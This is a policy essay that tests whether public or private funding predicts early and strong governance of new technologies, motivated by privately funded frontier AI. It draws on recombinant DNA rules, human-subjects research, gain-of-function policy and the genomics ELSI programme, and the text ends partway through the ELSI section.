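# Does the funder of a transformative technology predict how early and how strongly it is governed?

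## What does it mean to say that funding predicts governance?

Public money paid for much of the early work on nuclear power, space flight and the internet. Firms and private investors paid for social media and for most genetically modified crops. Oversight has also varied widely. The operator of a nuclear reactor needs a government licence before starting it up, while social media companies signed up hundreds of millions of users without asking any authority's permission. Whether oversight varies with funding has become a more pressing question in technology policy because private companies finance frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time. Some writers fear that governments will therefore oversee it late and weakly.

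*Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Eunji Emily Kim, 2026) makes the case from the history of the internet. In 1969 ARPANET, a network financed by the US Defense Department, linked four university computers. For two decades the department's research agency set the research agenda, federal agencies defined the protocols (the shared rules for passing data between computers) and universities built the technical foundations. Private firms worked within a framework that the state had designed. The state, Kim writes, was "not just a funder" but "structurally embedded" in the work. When businesses moved onto the internet in large numbers in the early 1990s, the publicly designed protocols stayed in place, so the state kept some control through regulation, standard-setting and government purchasing. On her account, private AI laboratories have ended this arrangement because they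 built their models with private capital and on their own frameworks. She cites Stanford University's AI Index, which attributes nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024 to industry.

Kim thinks that when the state does not help lay a technology's foundations, it loses influence over how developers build the technology and knowledge of where it is heading. She argues that nobody can govern a technology without some idea of what it is turning into. The loss of knowledge is harder to blame on private funding because, as Kim adds, the firms do not fully understand their systems either, and a public laboratory that scaled up the same models would presumably be just as surprised by them.

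Officials have drawn a similar contrast. Sullivan (2024), then President Biden's national security adviser, said in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* that three features set AI apart from earlier technologies: its speed, the uncertainty about its growth, and private leadership. Government, he said, had taken an early and critical role in nuclear physics, space exploration, personal computing and the internet. Buchanan and Collins (2025), both former White House officials, worry in *The AI Grand Bargain* that policymakers will have to make hasty decisions about "a technology that government is not inventing". They want closer ties between the state and the companies, though they concede that these would not guarantee good decisions.

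The general claim is that technologies built with public money receive earlier and better oversight than technologies built with private money. None of these writers states it quite so strongly, and Kim gives a counterexample. When genetically modified organisms entered farming in the 1990s, she writes, governments did not run competing research programmes, but they did decide which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks and who had to demonstrate safety beforehand. She advises governments to set the terms on which people encounter AI, whoever builds it, which is closer to how they treated genetically modified crops than to how they treated the internet. So even for Kim, private money makes governing harder but not impossible, and the interesting question is how much harder.

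### Governing a technology while it can still change

David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, gives the usual definition of early oversight in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014). He defines anticipatory governance as a broad capacity, spread through society, "to manage emerging knowledge-based technologies while such management is still possible". In practice, it covers study, advice, rules or institutions meant to steer a technology before most of its harms have appeared.

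Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, divides anticipatory governance into three capacities. Foresight means laying out several plausible futures for discussion. Engagement is a two-way exchange between researchers and the public, and integration puts social scientists to work beside natural scientists during the research. His examples come from the nanotechnology centre he directed. Its staff ran a scenario workshop with a laboratory designing a table-top device to detect disease before symptoms appear, and the researchers later changed the focus of their work. In 2008 the centre held a citizens' forum on human enhancement at six places across the United States. He argues that the capacities depend on one another, since citizens need scenarios to deliberate about and researchers need to hear what citizens value.

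*Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002) called technological development largely unpredictable "and thus not subject to anticipatory governance". Guston's later work separates anticipation from prediction, which answers the objection that nobody can foresee what a technology will do. A town can adopt a building code without knowing when the next hurricane will come, and a laboratory can similarly prepare for several outcomes without assuming which will occur.

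The objection has a more general form, the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). According to *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), a technology is easiest to control in its early stages, when too little is known about its social harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Winickoff and Pfotenhauer, in a chapter for the OECD, add that early intervention can close off options nobody has yet explored, while late intervention runs into the investments that users and developers have already made.

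Collingridge's dilemma describes a tendency with many exceptions. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson recasts it as a tension between knowledge of a risk and the capacity to control it, and notes that both vary considerably from case to case. A new product may pollute in a familiar way, for example, so regulators understand the hazard from the start. Collingridge himself thought the dilemma could be managed, and his remedies included keeping several technical options open and making decisions that could be corrected with experience.

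In these terms, the claim that public money brings early governance means that a state that funds a technology gains knowledge or control of it sooner than a state that only watches. Parson's article supports the part about control, at least for laboratories. He writes that scientific research "is subject to strong control mechanisms, through public funding". The article offers much less support for control over products that have left the laboratory, because controls on research no longer apply to them.

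### Whose money, and at what stage

Calling a technology publicly funded mixes up three questions: who paid for the work that first made it function (its origin funding), who paid to scale it from a working prototype to something millions of people could use, and who owned or bought the result.

The internet shows that a technology can have different funders at different stages. The Defense Department paid for the invention, and private firms paid for much of the expansion after the early 1990s. The web became commercial, while the protocols underneath kept their public design. AI also has a mixed funding history. Sullivan noted in the same speech that the Defense Department and other agencies funded a large share of AI work in the twentieth century. Buchanan and Collins also trace AI's roots to government-funded science, but observe that "scaling up AI has been essentially a private-sector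 activity".

This complicates Kim's contrast between the internet and AI, because both count as public if sorted by who funded their origins and both look largely private if sorted by who paid for mass expansion. The contrast still holds for one layer of each technology. Public agencies paid for the protocols on which every later internet service runs, whereas firms paid for the large models on which later AI products run. That difference may well matter for governance, but it concerns a particular component at a particular time, and a forecaster who remembers only "public" and "private" will misapply it. The payer and the builder can also differ within a single stage. Private companies, including DuPont, General Electric and Chrysler, did essential work on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb at public expense.

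Funding could affect governance in four ways. An agency can attach conditions to its grants, which bind a developer only because it accepts the money. It can set aside a fixed share of a research budget for studying ethical, legal and social effects, though Guston and Sarewitz thought this arrangement was poorly connected to the making of science policy. A state that owns the laboratories or plants can give orders where it would otherwise need legislation. And when the state withdraws and leaves a technology to the market, its conditions and its ownership may lapse together, so that a public invention has no more oversight than a private one. This last effect works against the claim that funding predicts governance, so knowing that a government paid for an invention is of little use in predicting its governance unless one also knows whether the government stayed involved.

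### A scale for timing and strength

Guston counts far more than legislation as governance. Between going ahead with a technology and banning it, he lists licences, liability, standards, testing regimes, codes of conduct, public education and protest. A score from 0 to 4 ranks these measures so that cases can be compared. It depends on how many developers a measure binds and whether an authority can stop them in advance.

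| Governance level | What is in place | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Until Arie Haagen-Smit linked Los Angeles smog to car exhaust in the 1950s, nobody oversaw the gases that cause it. |
| 1 | Organised study or advice | In 2003 the US Congress set up a research programme on the societal side of nanotechnology. |
| 2 | A voluntary code or a funding condition | The US government suspended funding for experiments that could make lethal influenza viruses spread among mammals, a step that did not bind laboratories without federal money. |
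| 3 | Law binding on every developer | Laws that phase out chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer, apply to every producer. |
| 4 | Prior permission, with power to stop | Where the developer of a genetically modified crop must show that it is safe before planting, the authority can refuse. |

Each score records the strongest measure in force in one country at one date. Some cases are hard to place. The 2003 nanotechnology Act, as Guston describes it, also required the National Science Foundation's large research centres to address the societal implications of their work. This resembles a funding condition, but it asked the centres for more study, so level 1 fits better. Level 2 is also broad, since it includes both a voluntary code that a company can drop at any time and a grant condition that could close a university laboratory.

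The scale measures the strength of governance, which is a poor guide to its quality. Nuclear power and civil aviation are heavily controlled and have good safety records, yet Parson acknowledges that they may be governed too cautiously, with some controls that are costly or useless. A technology at level 4 could be worse governed than one at level 2. Strength is the part of "better" that an observer can judge from statutes and grant rules without first deciding what the right policy would have been.

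A measure counts as early if it is in place before first use or within five years after it. First use means the first sale of the technology or its first use by the general public. For a product first sold in 1990, a law in force by 1995 is early and the same law in 1997 is late. Collingridge's argument supports a cutoff near first use, because many more people have a stake in a technology once it is on sale. But no theory implies exactly five years, so a case that misses by a few months should be treated as borderline. The rule works badly for technologies whose experiments are themselves dangerous, because a measure can arrive years before the first sale and still be too late for the riskiest work.

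Timing and strength need separate scores because they often differ. Cars are the standard example of late but firm control. Manufacturers had put millions of dirty vehicles on the road before regulators began to clean them up. The nanotechnology Act, by contrast, was early and weak. Averaging the two scores would make these histories look alike. The Collingridge dilemma gives a reason to expect early governance to be weak, since legislators who know little about a technology will find it easier to commission a study than to pass a prohibition. It is quite possible that public funding leads to early advice but has no effect on binding law. The claim that funding predicts governance would then be right about timing and wrong about strength, which a single score would hide.

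### Prediction and cause

Funding predicts governance if knowing who paid improves a guess about the oversight that followed. On the scale above, that would mean, for instance, that a larger share of publicly funded technologies than of privately funded ones reach level 3 early:

P(level 3 or higher, early | public money) > P(level 3 or higher, early | private money)

with the stage of funding held the same on both sides. Funding causes governance if changing the funder, and nothing else, would change the level. The inequality can hold without that being true.

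Commercial promise could influence both who funds a technology and how it is governed. Buchanan and Collins observe that nuclear weapons and space flight had no immediate commercial applications, whereas the business case for modern AI was strong enough for capital markets to finance it at a scale that once required a government. Kim makes a related remark about the internet, which private investors held back from until they could see whether it would be profitable. The prospect of profit therefore helps determine who funds a technology and how many companies and customers will later resist rules, which is the late-stage obstacle in Collingridge's dilemma. A technology that promises quick profits could attract private funding and escape regulation for the same reason. The funder would then be a decent predictor of governance, but switching to public funding would leave the resistance largely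 unchanged.

A technology's danger could explain both who funds it and how strictly it is governed. Governments paid for nuclear research because of the bomb, and fear of the technology gave them a reason to control it whoever paid. Parson attributes the strict control of reactors to their small number, their technically competent operators and a dread of accidents so widespread that nobody seriously opposes strict control in principle. He does cite public funding as an advantage in governing risky laboratory research, alongside a small and closely connected community of scientists. RAND, a research organisation, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering and identified three themes: the need for agreement on norms, the difference between governing physical and non-physical things, and the role of partnerships between government and industry. Only the partnerships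 relate even loosely to who pays.

A correlation between funding and governance is enough for guessing how a new technology will be governed, given its current funding, provided that the new case resembles the old ones. But anyone who proposes that the state should fund a technology in order to control it, or who forecasts what would happen if the funding changed, needs the causal claim that funding affects governance.

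The best evidence on whether funding affects governance would come from comparing different funders of the same technology, in the same country and the same years. Guston (2012), in *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?*, mentions such a pair in synthetic biology, the design of new biological systems. The National Science Foundation funded one of the two major American efforts, the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center, and private money funded the other, at the Venter Institute. Guston judged that neither had built a robust capacity for anticipatory governance, despite real efforts. Two organisations are a very small sample, and Guston is a leading advocate of anticipatory governance whose standards may be high. He was also assessing what the institutions had built for themselves, not the law that bound them. Still, public funding had made no visible difference in the one nearly fair comparison.

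## Why did the rules for recombinant DNA stop where federal money stopped?

Synthetic biology offered only two organisations to compare, but recombinant DNA offers a whole field. From 1976, the US government had safety rules for the laboratories it funded but no equivalent for laboratories doing the same experiments with private money. Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Inside a living cell, often a bacterium, it can make the cell produce something new to it, such as human insulin.

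### From a letter to a rulebook

Biologists worried about recombinant DNA before any government did. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg lectured at a summer school in Sicily in 1971 on joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. About eighty people then stayed up until around midnight discussing the hazards and prospects. Nobody could predict how such combinations would behave. *E. coli*, the bacterium that most laboratories used to copy the new molecules, commonly lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria. *Trust in Science* recounts that researchers feared it might acquire genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or sequences from viruses that cause cancer.

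In June 1973 the participants in a Gordon Conference, a small scientific meeting in New Hampshire, voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The chairs were Maxine Singer of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, and Dieter Söll of Yale. In their letter, quoted in Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, they warned that hybrid molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public" and asked for a committee to recommend "specific actions or guidelines".

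The Academy turned to Berg and a group of colleagues, who reported in 1974. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, they asked that scientists postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the risk, that the NIH set up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and that experts from several countries meet. The pause was voluntary, and the request applied equally to biologists with and without federal grants. Most of the field seems to have complied.

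About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most recombinant DNA work could go ahead behind suitable barriers and that a few experiments should wait. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the meeting adopted the principles that containment should be part of an experiment's design and that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment keeps the organism in the room, and *CRISPR as agent* describes four levels of it in the Asilomar statement. Biological containment uses weakened bacteria that are unlikely to survive if they escape.

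The new NIH committee went through three drafts before it agreed on rules in December 1975. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's new director, also wanted a public hearing, which took place in February 1976. The NIH released its Guidelines on 23 June. The announcement, NIH (1976), described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The Guidelines banned some experiments and required a set combination of physical and biological containment for each kind they permitted. On the scale from 0 to 4 this is a level 2 measure. It was also early, since American regulators did not approve human insulin, the first medicine made with recombinant DNA, until 1982.

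### A condition attached to a grant

No statute backed the Guidelines. The NIH director had long had the authority to set guidelines for investigators the agency supports, and, as Fredrickson explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the director could do so without a hearing or public comment. Scientists who accepted NIH money agreed to follow the Guidelines, and the agency could withhold money from laboratories that ignored them.

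The main advantage of this approach was speed. By the spring of 1976, Fredrickson writes, scientists were becoming less willing to follow the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar, and critics in several towns were threatening to regulate or prohibit the research themselves. He issued the Guidelines before the NIH had produced the environmental impact statement that a 1969 law requires of federal agencies whose actions may significantly affect the environment. In May 1977 opponents filed two lawsuits against the NIH, one of which, from the campaign group Friends of the Earth, sought to halt all recombinant research. The government won the other case in March 1978, partly because the statement was finished by then. Public funding thus let opponents sue under the 1969 law, which they could not have used against a drug company because it applies to the actions of federal agencies.

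The Guidelines' weak point was their coverage. They governed only the NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, and the agency merely expected everyone else to adopt them. It also tried persuasion, planning to send copies to about 25,000 grantees and contractors and to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment procedures. The request to journals could reach private laboratories, but only those that wanted to publish.

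Other agencies then copied the condition. In July 1976, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits wrote to President Ford asking him to extend the Guidelines to all federal and private research, and an interagency committee began work on it that autumn. Covering federal research was easy. Fredrickson (1977), in *An Overview of the Role of NIH and Other Federal Agencies*, reported that only the NIH, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture were then supporting recombinant DNA research. All three endorsed the Guidelines for the work they funded. The Defense Department, NASA and the government's energy research agency promised to apply them to any such research they might support later. Fredrickson remarked in passing that federal agencies were probably responsible for at least 90 percent of the country's recombinant DNA research at the time.

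Regulating private research required another legal basis, and a subcommittee of the regulatory agencies looked for one with help from their lawyers. The workplace safety law did not cover the self-employed and gave inspectors limited access to many laboratories. The law on toxic substances probably covered most recombinant molecules, as chemicals, but it exempted small quantities used in research. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, had petitioned the government to use its powers over communicable disease, but officials would then have had to assume that recombinant organisms caused human disease and could spread it, which nobody knew. The committee concluded that no existing law, or combination of laws, clearly covered all the research, and that any attempt to regulate under them might well fail in court.

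Fredrickson did not want the NIH to fill the gap. He told the Academy's forum in March 1977 that the NIH had helped to set the standards, and that it would be wrong for the same body to inspect laboratories and punish them. He added that existing law covered many commercial uses, through the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. A firm that wanted to sell a medicine made with recombinant DNA would face a regulator regardless of who had paid for the research. The gap was therefore in private research that had not yet led to a product.

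### What the firms did

Johnson wrote in 1982 that most industries had decided to comply with the Guidelines voluntarily, and later writers have generally agreed. But she gives no count of firms and no inspection results, and it is hard to see who could have collected them. The interagency committee had wanted review before each project, a national registry, inspections and penalties. The federal government had none of these for private work. As late as 1980 a senator proposed a law requiring private laboratories to notify the government of their activities, so presumably no general duty to do so existed.

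Firms had a reason to keep quiet even when they followed the rules, because, as Fredrickson admits, the NIH had limited power to protect commercial secrets in firms' submissions to its advisory committee. They also had reasons to comply, since Congress was considering penalties and several towns were considering bans. Pharmaceutical companies met NIH staff in 1978 to discuss their problems with the proposed revisions, which they would have had little reason to do if they meant to ignore the Guidelines. Voluntary compliance was probably widespread, but the evidence for this is informed opinion. A rule that nobody can check may work well while people fear the hazard or Congress, but the late 1970s do not show how well the Guidelines would have held up under strong commercial pressure.

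### Twelve bills and a city ordinance

Members of the 95th Congress (1977–1978) introduced twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA research. Some would have licensed researchers and laboratories, and at least one would have stopped the research until the government had assessed the risk. In April 1977, Kennedy introduced the Carter administration's bill, S. 1217, which started from the interagency committee's conclusion that only a federal statute could extend the Guidelines to all research. He then rewrote the bill radically. S. 1217 and a 1978 House bill, H.R. 11192, got through committee, but neither reached the floor.

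Fredrickson's explanation is that scientists lobbied hard against the bills and legislators lost enthusiasm. He contributed to this. In February 1977 the NIH invited leading scientists to read passages from the proposed laws, including the heavy penalties, and he later wrote that he hoped nobody would try again to pass such a law. Not all biologists opposed a federal law. Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University told the 1977 forum, somewhat to his own surprise, that he wanted one because a patchwork of local rules would end in chaos. The bills' supporters also disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local ones.

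The penalties and the lobbying against them cannot fully explain why Congress passed no general law, because a much milder bill also failed. S. 2234, which Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced in January 1980, would only have required people outside the Guidelines to notify the government of what they were doing. Congress took no action on it. By then many biologists thought that they had exaggerated the danger. Congress may also have had less reason to act because the funding condition already covered most of the research and industry was thought to be following the Guidelines, which left only a small and rather abstract gap. If so, the funding condition brought early oversight but also made a general law less likely. No source tests this explanation directly, but it fits the order of events.

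Local governments could regulate research within their limits no matter who paid for it. On the evening the NIH announced its Guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes what followed. A citizens' review board met twice a week through the autumn to hear scientists explain their experiments, while a complete ban remained possible. In February 1977 the city council passed an ordinance that went beyond the federal requirements, with a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and several other university towns had similar debates.

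Oversight in Cambridge therefore stood at level 3 or higher while the country as a whole remained at level 2. The city later became one of the world's centres of biotechnology, so the ordinance evidently did not drive the industry away. But Cambridge had Harvard and MIT, and a town with less to attract the industry might have fared differently.

### Loosening the rules

By Fredrickson's own account, the Guidelines needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was to turn into an epidemic germ. But the rules contained no procedure for amending them, and they hardly changed for two and a half years. In December 1978 the NIH published a new version, which exempted many experiments, lowered the containment for others and set out a procedure for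 further changes. The advisory committee also gained fourteen members, six of them from outside biology.

After that the rules loosened quickly. In January 1980 the NIH reduced the physical containment for some experiments with the K-12 strain, which about 80 percent of all studies used, and let many investigators notify a local committee instead of the agency. It relaxed the requirements further in November and exempted research with the strain altogether in July 1981.

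The researchers David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed in 1981 to turn the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. Susan Gottesman, who chaired a working group on the revision, offered an alternative that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The advisory committee voted for her version by 17 to 3 in February 1982, and the NIH adopted it that April. Most of the content had become much lighter, but the Guidelines remained mandatory for those institutions and are still a term and condition of NIH awards (NIH, 2026).

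An agency that can impose a condition without Congress can also relax it without Congress. This helped with recombinant DNA, because the early estimates of danger were too high and a statute passed in 1977 might have kept the heavy containment in place for years. It would be a weakness if an agency relaxed its rules because its grantees found them inconvenient, and most of the biologists on the committee had an interest in the outcome.

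### Money or the scientists' own initiative?

Governance began early more because of the scientists than because of their funding. They raised the alarm before any funder asked them to, and the 1974 pause worked without a financial penalty. Concern about funding sometimes even led scientists to resist precautions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes an earlier meeting at Asilomar, in 1973, where Francis Black of Yale complained that safety precautions would "inevitably reduce the number of grants available". He thought the hope of controlling cancer justified some risk.

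Public money was still closely involved. Singer worked for the NIH, and the Academy, the National Science Foundation and the NIH supported the 1975 conference. The bibliographic record of the conference's published statement, *Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), lists US government support. Scientists who depend on grants may naturally take their worries to the agency that funds them, and these scientists knew that the agency could act. Perhaps nine-tenths of the field had federal money, so there was no separate group of privately funded biologists whose behaviour would show whether the initiative depended on the funding.

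Federal funding is a much better explanation for what happened after Asilomar. It turned a fading voluntary agreement into a binding rule and determined where that rule stopped. If a drug company had taken over the costs of a project from the NIH in 1977, at a laboratory with no other federal support, the bacteria and the hazard would have been the same, but the obligation to contain them would have disappeared. This comes close to the causal test, in which only the funder changes. Funding did cause governance, at level 2 and for research. Its effect on what laboratories did was smaller if firms followed the Guidelines anyway.

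### Experiments on people

Federal rules for research on human subjects have the same limit. The Common Rule, which a group of federal agencies adopted jointly in 1991, requires informed consent and review by an ethics board. It covers research that those agencies conduct or support, and many universities have chosen to apply it to their other research.

A Facebook experiment fell outside the Common Rule, the federal policy for protecting human research subjects. For one week in January 2012, the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, leaving out some posts with positive words for one group and some with negative words for another. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones, though the effects were tiny. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, and two academic co-authors published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy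 of Sciences* in June 2014, and many users were angry to learn that they might have taken part without being asked. The journal's editor published an expression of concern but acknowledged that a private company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Cornell University, where one of the co-authors worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's researchers had seen only the results.

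A university team with a federal grant would have needed a board's approval to run the same test, and either the users' consent or a formal decision to waive it. Private drug trials do face similar rules, because the Food and Drug Administration applies them to trials of the products it regulates, whoever pays. As with recombinant DNA, private developers who no longer need a grant come under public rules when they want to sell a regulated product. A few places have also extended federal rules to privately funded research, as Cambridge did. A 2002 Maryland law applies the federal standard to all research on people in the state.

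### Dangerous pathogens

Fifty years after the Guidelines, the federal government still governs the most worrying biological research mainly through grants. Gain-of-function research alters an infectious agent in ways that can make it more harmful or transmissible, often to learn how it might evolve or to help design vaccines. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety. The Federal Select Agent Program is a partial exception, since it controls who may possess, use or transfer listed agents and toxins, including in private laboratories. Otherwise, federal policy generally does not reach privately funded research.

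On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that seemed likely to extend oversight to research that received no federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered. It directed the White House science office to replace the existing oversight policy within 120 days, and to develop and carry out a strategy for governing research without federal funding.

The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it eight days later (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which includes making an agent more transmissible, helping it evade vaccines and reconstructing an extinct agent. An independent board must first review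 work that might fall into this category. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and its eligibility for up to five years.

Private research is covered only in a footnote, which acknowledges that stopping all such work by American organisations would take a new statute and leaves privately funded research to an interagency working group that will "explore" further measures. More than fourteen months after the order called for a strategy, the government had only assigned the question to this group, and no strategy appears to have been published by early December 2026.

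The policy applies the funding condition about as broadly as it can. An institution that takes any federal money for the life sciences must also identify dangerous experiments in its laboratories that others fund, and report them every year to its main federal funder. Institutions without federal money are "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight and warned that failing to do so may affect their chances of grants and contracts later. This may persuade a biotechnology start-up that hopes for federal work, but it gives the government little influence over a wealthy company or donor with no such hopes. A ban on federal funding could possibly push some experiments towards those companies and donors.

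Scientists have objected to the ban on other grounds. The American Society for Microbiology fears that the ban's broad definitions will hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. Such critics would probably object more strongly to a statute, as biologists did in 1977. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* lists extending oversight to private research under certain circumstances as an option for Congress. But the Risky Research Review Act, one of the main bills before Congress, would create a board to review only proposals for federal funding.

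The NIH is moving the limit of its rules in a similar way. In 1976 the Guidelines bound the research that the NIH supported. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft successor that would cover laboratory research with all kinds of biohazard. It would apply to all such research at any institution that receives any NIH money, including projects that others pay for, but would drop genetically modified plants, which the present Guidelines include. For institutions with no NIH funding, the agency asks the public how it might encourage voluntary compliance, much as it did in 1976.

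A newer policy reaches private DNA suppliers through their federally funded customers. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued rules on synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from commercial suppliers and which someone could use to build a pathogen. From October 2027, when the rules take full effect, recipients of federal life sciences money may buy only from suppliers that verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. A supplier that wants this business must meet the standard even if it has never had a grant. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. The Initiative, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological risks, wants Congress to merge two pending bills, S. 3741 and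 H.R. 10197, into a law covering every supplier. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market, since those that screen have had to compete with firms that skip the safeguards.

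## What did setting money aside for ethics achieve in genomics and nanotechnology?

A set-aside reserves a share of a research budget for studying a technology's effects. Unlike the funding conditions on recombinant DNA, which obliged laboratories to contain their experiments, it puts no duty on laboratories. The agency pays scholars and hopes that people with authority will use the findings. The United States first tried this on a large scale in the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA, which ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost about $3 billion.

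### A promise at a press conference

James Watson became the first head of the NIH's genome office in 1988. At a press conference that October, a reporter's question prompted him to promise 3 to 5 percent of the budget for studying the social effects of the new genetics. Juengst (1996), who ran the resulting programme from 1990 to 1994, tells the story in *Self-Critical Federal Science?*. Two planning reports had warned that insurers and employers might use genetic test results against people, but nobody had suggested that the project itself should pay to study the problem. Watson's promise surprised both biologists and the congressional subcommittee that funded the NIH. One senior NIH official asked him why he wanted to subsidise "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'".

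The programme became known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. It began with 3 percent of the NIH's genome budget and reached 5 percent in 1991. The Department of Energy, which paid for the rest of the federal project, had made no similar commitment. At a Senate hearing in 1989, Al Gore, then a Tennessee senator, told a department official that setting money aside would show whether the department should be taken seriously. Watson warned more bluntly that Congress would "chop your head off", according to Hanna (1995) in *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program*, a critical review for the Institute of Medicine. The department agreed to 3 percent. In June 1993 Congress turned Watson's promise into law by requiring the NIH's genome centre to spend at least 5 percent of its budget on ethical and legal issues.

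Public money mattered a good deal here. Watson could create the programme with a single statement because he controlled a federal budget, and Gore could embarrass the Department of Energy because it depended on Congress for its money. A senator would have had no such hold over a private company. The programme also started early, with the NIH already inviting grant applications in 1989, before the sequencing officially began.

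Watson's motives for setting the money aside were probably mixed. Hanna reports that some observers saw it as an "unavoidable political tax" he accepted to get his science done, and that others praised him for heading off premature regulation. If the second group was right, the set-aside served partly to keep binding rules away. But people who worked closely with Watson told her that he sincerely believed the studies were needed.

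### What the money bought

By the end of fiscal year 1999 the NIH had spent more than $58 million on ELSI and the Department of Energy about $18.2 million. Together they had supported more than 285 research and education projects, according to *A Review and Analysis of the ELSI Research Programs* (2000), which was written by ERPEG, a group of eight outside experts appointed by the two agencies. The department later closed its programme, but the NIH's has continued under what is now the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) and received $23.53 million in fiscal 2023. These sums are large for ethicists but small by the standards of genome science. Juengst points out that ELSI had spent a little over $10 million in total by 1993, as much as a single genome researcher received in that year alone.

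The money built a field. Dolan, Lee and Cho report in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (2022) that before the programme, officials had almost no literature on the social effects of a new technology to draw on, and that the field's scholars have since produced thousands of articles and books. All three work in the field, but ERPEG reached the same view in 2000. ERPEG also thought that some of the early projects had done little more than identify issues and stimulate discussion among researchers.

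Some of the work changed medical practice. Once scientists had identified the mutations that cause cystic fibrosis, healthy people could be tested to see whether they might pass the disease to their children. An earlier screening programme, for sickle cell disease, had led employers and insurers to discriminate against Black Americans, and most experts doubted that clinics were ready for another. ELSI paid research teams to find out whether people wanted the test, how they reacted to the result and what counselling they needed. The American Society of Human Genetics urged doctors to hold off on testing until the studies were complete. Other NIH institutes then began similar studies of tests for cancer and other diseases. On the scale from 0 to 4, this is level 1 with some effect at level 2, because doctors who followed the advice did so voluntarily.

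The programme had much more trouble influencing law. A House committee complained in 1992 that there was no process for turning ELSI research into recommendations for Congress. Hanna thought this was the basic flaw in the design, since the programme had no authority over policy and its scholars published mostly in academic journals that few legislators read. In a planning paper that NHGRI published, advisers to the institute wrote that the programme's educational projects, which took almost a quarter of the budget, had an uncertain effect on what doctors or the public knew about genetics. They also wrote that the institute, as an agency for funding research, had "no mandate to oversee the development of policies" on matters such as discrimination and access to health care.

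Juengst answers that critics were looking for one official channel when the programme used many. His best example concerns the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. ELSI's working group, a small panel of outside experts who advised both agencies, asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission whether the Act stopped employers from rejecting healthy people because of a genetic test. The Commission initially said that it did not. After three years of argument involving ELSI grantees, a Senate committee and the Justice Department, it changed its position in 1995. The new guidance did not bind the courts, but the Commission later used the Act against a railway company that had secretly tested workers for a predisposition to carpal tunnel syndrome, and the case was settled. Without the working group's question, the Commission might not have considered the point until much later.

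### Could the programme criticise its own funder?

Lori Andrews, a law professor, took over as chair of the working group in 1995 and resigned in February 1996. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson as director of the genome centre, had vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews accused the centre of interfering with the group's budget and public positions, and Collins of beginning to "stack" its membership. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy had limits because it was not a free-standing commission. The sociologist Troy Duster, who replaced Andrews for a time, wanted the group to be independent of the centre. He also asked why 95 percent of the money should go to sequencing and 5 percent to social consequences, and suggested an even split.

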